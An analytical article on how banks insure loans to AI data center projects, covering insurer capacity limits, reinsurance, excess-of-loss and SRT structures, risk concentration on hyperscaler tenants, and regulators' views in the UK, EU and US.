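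The expected loss is $1.4 million a year in both cases. But EU and UK rules broadly require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected only once in 200 years. For these policies on their own, that loss is $14 million if the defaults are unrelated and $70 million if ten loans share a tenant. A large insurer with many other kinds of business would need less extra capital than this, but the shared tenant would still make the policies more expensive to write.

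Long loans use up an insurer's limits for years. An insurer with a $400 million limit for five-year loans can take on an average of only $80 million of new cover a year once that limit is full. If it used the same limit for trade invoices that customers pay after three months, it could write $1.6 billion of cover a year.

Like SRT investors, insurers have little loss history to go on. IACPM found that insurers paid all the claims that banks reported in 2023 and 2024, but that doesn't show how often data center projects will fail. Recamara reported in April that, according to Rajat Rana, a lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, different data centers were giving investors different estimates of how long their chips would last. An insurer that doesn't trust its estimate of the risk can charge more or set a lower limit.

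### Ways to add capacity

The most direct way to increase insurers' total capacity is to bring in more of them, since each has its own limits. Willis counted 75 insurers in its 2025 survey, up from 67 the year before. New insurers add capacity for data center loans only if they are willing to cover them.

Insurers can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If an insurer passes half of every policy to a reinsurer and counts only the half it keeps toward its limit, it can write $800 million of coverage with $400 million of room. But a reinsurer may work with dozens of insurers that all cover projects with the same tenants, so it can reach the same kind of limit.

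Wolfson said insurers' limits were leading to work on "excess-of-loss" and portfolio policies for banks and private credit funds. An excess-of-loss policy pays only for losses above an agreed amount, usually up to a maximum. On a $1 billion pool of loans, an insurer that covers 60% of every loan could owe up to $600 million. If it instead covers losses between $50 million and $200 million, it owes at most $150 million. The bank then bears the first $50 million of losses and any losses above $200 million.

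Dividing losses this way usually brings the deal under the capital rules for SRTs, and insurers are already expanding in that market. They covered about €4.7 billion of SRT slices in 2025, up from €2.7 billion in 2024, according to a separate IACPM survey of 14 insurers (Claims Journal, 2026). The insurers expected to take part in about 50% more deals in 2026. Insurers active in these deals include Munich Re, AXA, AXIS and Liberty Mutual.

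At the end of 2025, insurers had €10.9 billion of SRT cover outstanding on slices of loan pools worth €366 billion, or about €34 of loans per euro of cover. In ordinary credit risk insurance, the ratio is about $2.30 of loans per dollar of cover. SRTs therefore let insurers take part in far more lending per euro of cover, but fairly small losses on a pool can use up all their cover. Most new SRT business in 2025 involved loans to companies, and another fifth involved home mortgages, so data centers were probably a small part of it.

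Capital markets investors can add capacity too, mainly by buying SRTs directly. Like insurers, they may already have as much data center debt as they want.

### Proposals that only help with property insurance

Much larger figures appear in news about property and construction insurance. According to *Data center insurance's next challenges* (Snape, 2026), Aon, another broker, has a data center program with $5 billion of capacity. In July, Willis said global markets could provide up to $15 billion (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Willis urges data centre sector to rethink insurance buying amid AI demand*). Neither figure includes cover for a borrower's default.

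A proposal from Zurich, a large Swiss insurer, wouldn't help lenders either. Kelly Kinzer, its global head of construction and surety, expects insurers will increasingly need to discuss selling securities that pass data center risks to outside investors. The average value of a data center project in Zurich's portfolio has risen from $150 million to $3 billion in five years. But Claims Journal notes that investors in such securities take on the risk of physical damage, not the risk that the data center is unprofitable.

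A shortage of property insurance can still leave credit insurers with more risk. Delpuech (2026), writing for the rating agency S&P in *Viewpoint*, says that a single hyperscale campus can have an insurable value of $20 billion to $30 billion and that owners are keeping some of the most extreme risks themselves. If a fire destroyed underinsured equipment and the project company then defaulted, the bank could claim on its credit policy.

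### Credit markets under strain in October 2026

Banks were approaching insurers just as investors were becoming warier of AI debt. Duarte and Baigorri reported a rise in yields, and Meta's credit risk reached a record in late October after its plans to increase capital spending revived fears that it would issue more debt. The following week, Pablo Salame of Citadel described the market as "getting jammed."

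The cost of protection against a Meta default has reached a record, but a small increase in a very low risk can be enough to cause that. The record does not mean that investors expect Meta to default. Part of the increase in cost may come from banks and investors rushing to hedge their lending.

This strain gives banks more reason to buy insurance. Banks told IACPM they choose insurance over credit default swaps partly because no swaps exist for many borrowers, and partly because changes in a swap's market value affect the banks' accounts. Insuring a loan to a project company avoids both problems.

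But insurers see the same prices, and if investors are demanding higher returns on a hyperscaler's bonds, an insurer has little reason to cover a similar risk at last summer's premium. Higher yields also make it harder for projects to refinance, which raises the risk on policies the insurer has already sold and usually can't cancel. So insurers are likely to become more cautious when banks most want their help.

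### Whether the risk is spread or only moved

Even if insurers could cover all these loans, the financial system might not be safer. Insurers also invest in data centers, so a bank could pay to pass its risk to companies that already have a lot of it.

In March 2026, three officials at the Bank for International Settlements, Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, wrote that hyperscalers were engaged in "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work much like debt but mostly stay off their balance sheets. Projects like Hyperion, in which the hyperscaler keeps a minority stake and rents the building, are one example. The officials said these deals were increasing insurers' and private credit funds' exposure to hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

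For example, an insurance group might own $200 million of bonds that depend on Meta's rent and also insure $100 million of bank loans to another project that Meta rents. If Meta ran into serious trouble, the group could lose money on both. Its investment managers and credit underwriters may work in different companies, so the group would have to add up the exposures deliberately.

The officials also warned that some of the risk could come back to banks through their funding lines to these project companies. A bank could insure its direct loans and still lose money if one of those companies couldn't refinance.

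But insurance is meant to spread losses. In the earlier example of a $700 million loss on Barclays' debt, insurers covering 60% of every loan would pay $420 million, or $14 million each if 30 insurers split it equally. A large insurer with its own capital and many other lines of business could easily afford that.

The argument gets weaker if many banks insure the same kind of loan. If ten banks insured portfolios like this one with the same 30 insurers, and all suffered the same losses, each insurer would owe $140 million. It might be losing money on its investments at the same time.

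Insurers' existing illiquid investments may be manageable overall. S&P Global's *Insurance Brief* uses EU insurance supervisor data to show that European insurers' illiquid investments are large but limited relative to their total assets. German insurers have about €92 billion in illiquid, unlisted corporate investments. These figures cover far more than data centers, so they don't show how much any one insurer depends on AI.

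Rana, who worked on lawsuits over complex debt after the 2008 financial crisis, said that following data center finance felt like "deja vu". The obvious comparison is AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008. AIG had sold default protection on mortgage securities and had to hand over collateral as their prices fell. A credit risk insurer normally posts no collateral and pays only after a borrower misses a payment, so a fall in market prices would not drain its cash in the same way. It would still have to pay if many borrowers defaulted.

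Insurance can also increase total lending. In the IACPM survey, 91% of banks said one of their top three reasons for using it was to increase their lending capacity while staying within internal limits. If Barclays used $6 billion of cover to make $6 billion of new data center loans, insurers would take on that risk, but the bank's own risk would not fall.

Insurance probably spreads the loss from a few failed projects. Whether it would do so in a downturn across the AI industry depends on each insurer's total exposure, for which there are no public figures. The limits in the Willis survey are reassuring, because an insurer that turns away data center loans avoids the concentration that critics fear. But those limits protect an insurer only if it can identify the tenants behind its policies and counts its investments toward the limits as well.

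### What supervisors have said

Claims Journal reports that the Bank of England thinks SRTs in which insurers promise to pay but put up no cash could leave banks exposed in times of stress, because they depend on insurers being able to honor their guarantees. Ordinary credit risk insurance also depends on this. Katharine Braddick's more reassuring comments in November were about whether banks would amplify an AI shock, not whether insurers could pay.

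EU supervisors have focused on how much insurance should reduce the capital a bank must hold. In 2024, the European Banking Authority considered whether credit insurers deserved more favorable treatment than international standards allow. It concluded that neither the theory nor the data was strong enough to justify an exception. That decision affects how attractive insurance on data center loans is to EU banks, although the report was not about data centers.

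In the United States, attention has been on insurers as investors. By June 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state insurance regulators, was scrutinizing the credit risks of data center investments, according to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026). One concern was whether the ratings on those investments would prove accurate. Ratings help determine how much capital American insurers must hold, so an insurer with overrated data center debt could have too little capital to absorb its losses.

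US bank rules have also kept demand for credit insurance low. IACPM found that none of the ten banks with the most insured exposure was based in the Americas, which it partly blames on less favorable capital treatment outside Europe. In November, Marsh urged the Federal Reserve to ease its treatment of banks that insure AI loans. GTR reports that US regulators are rewriting their version of the international capital rules and that better treatment would help the insurance industry. With better treatment, more American banks would also compete with Barclays and HSBC for the limited data center cover.
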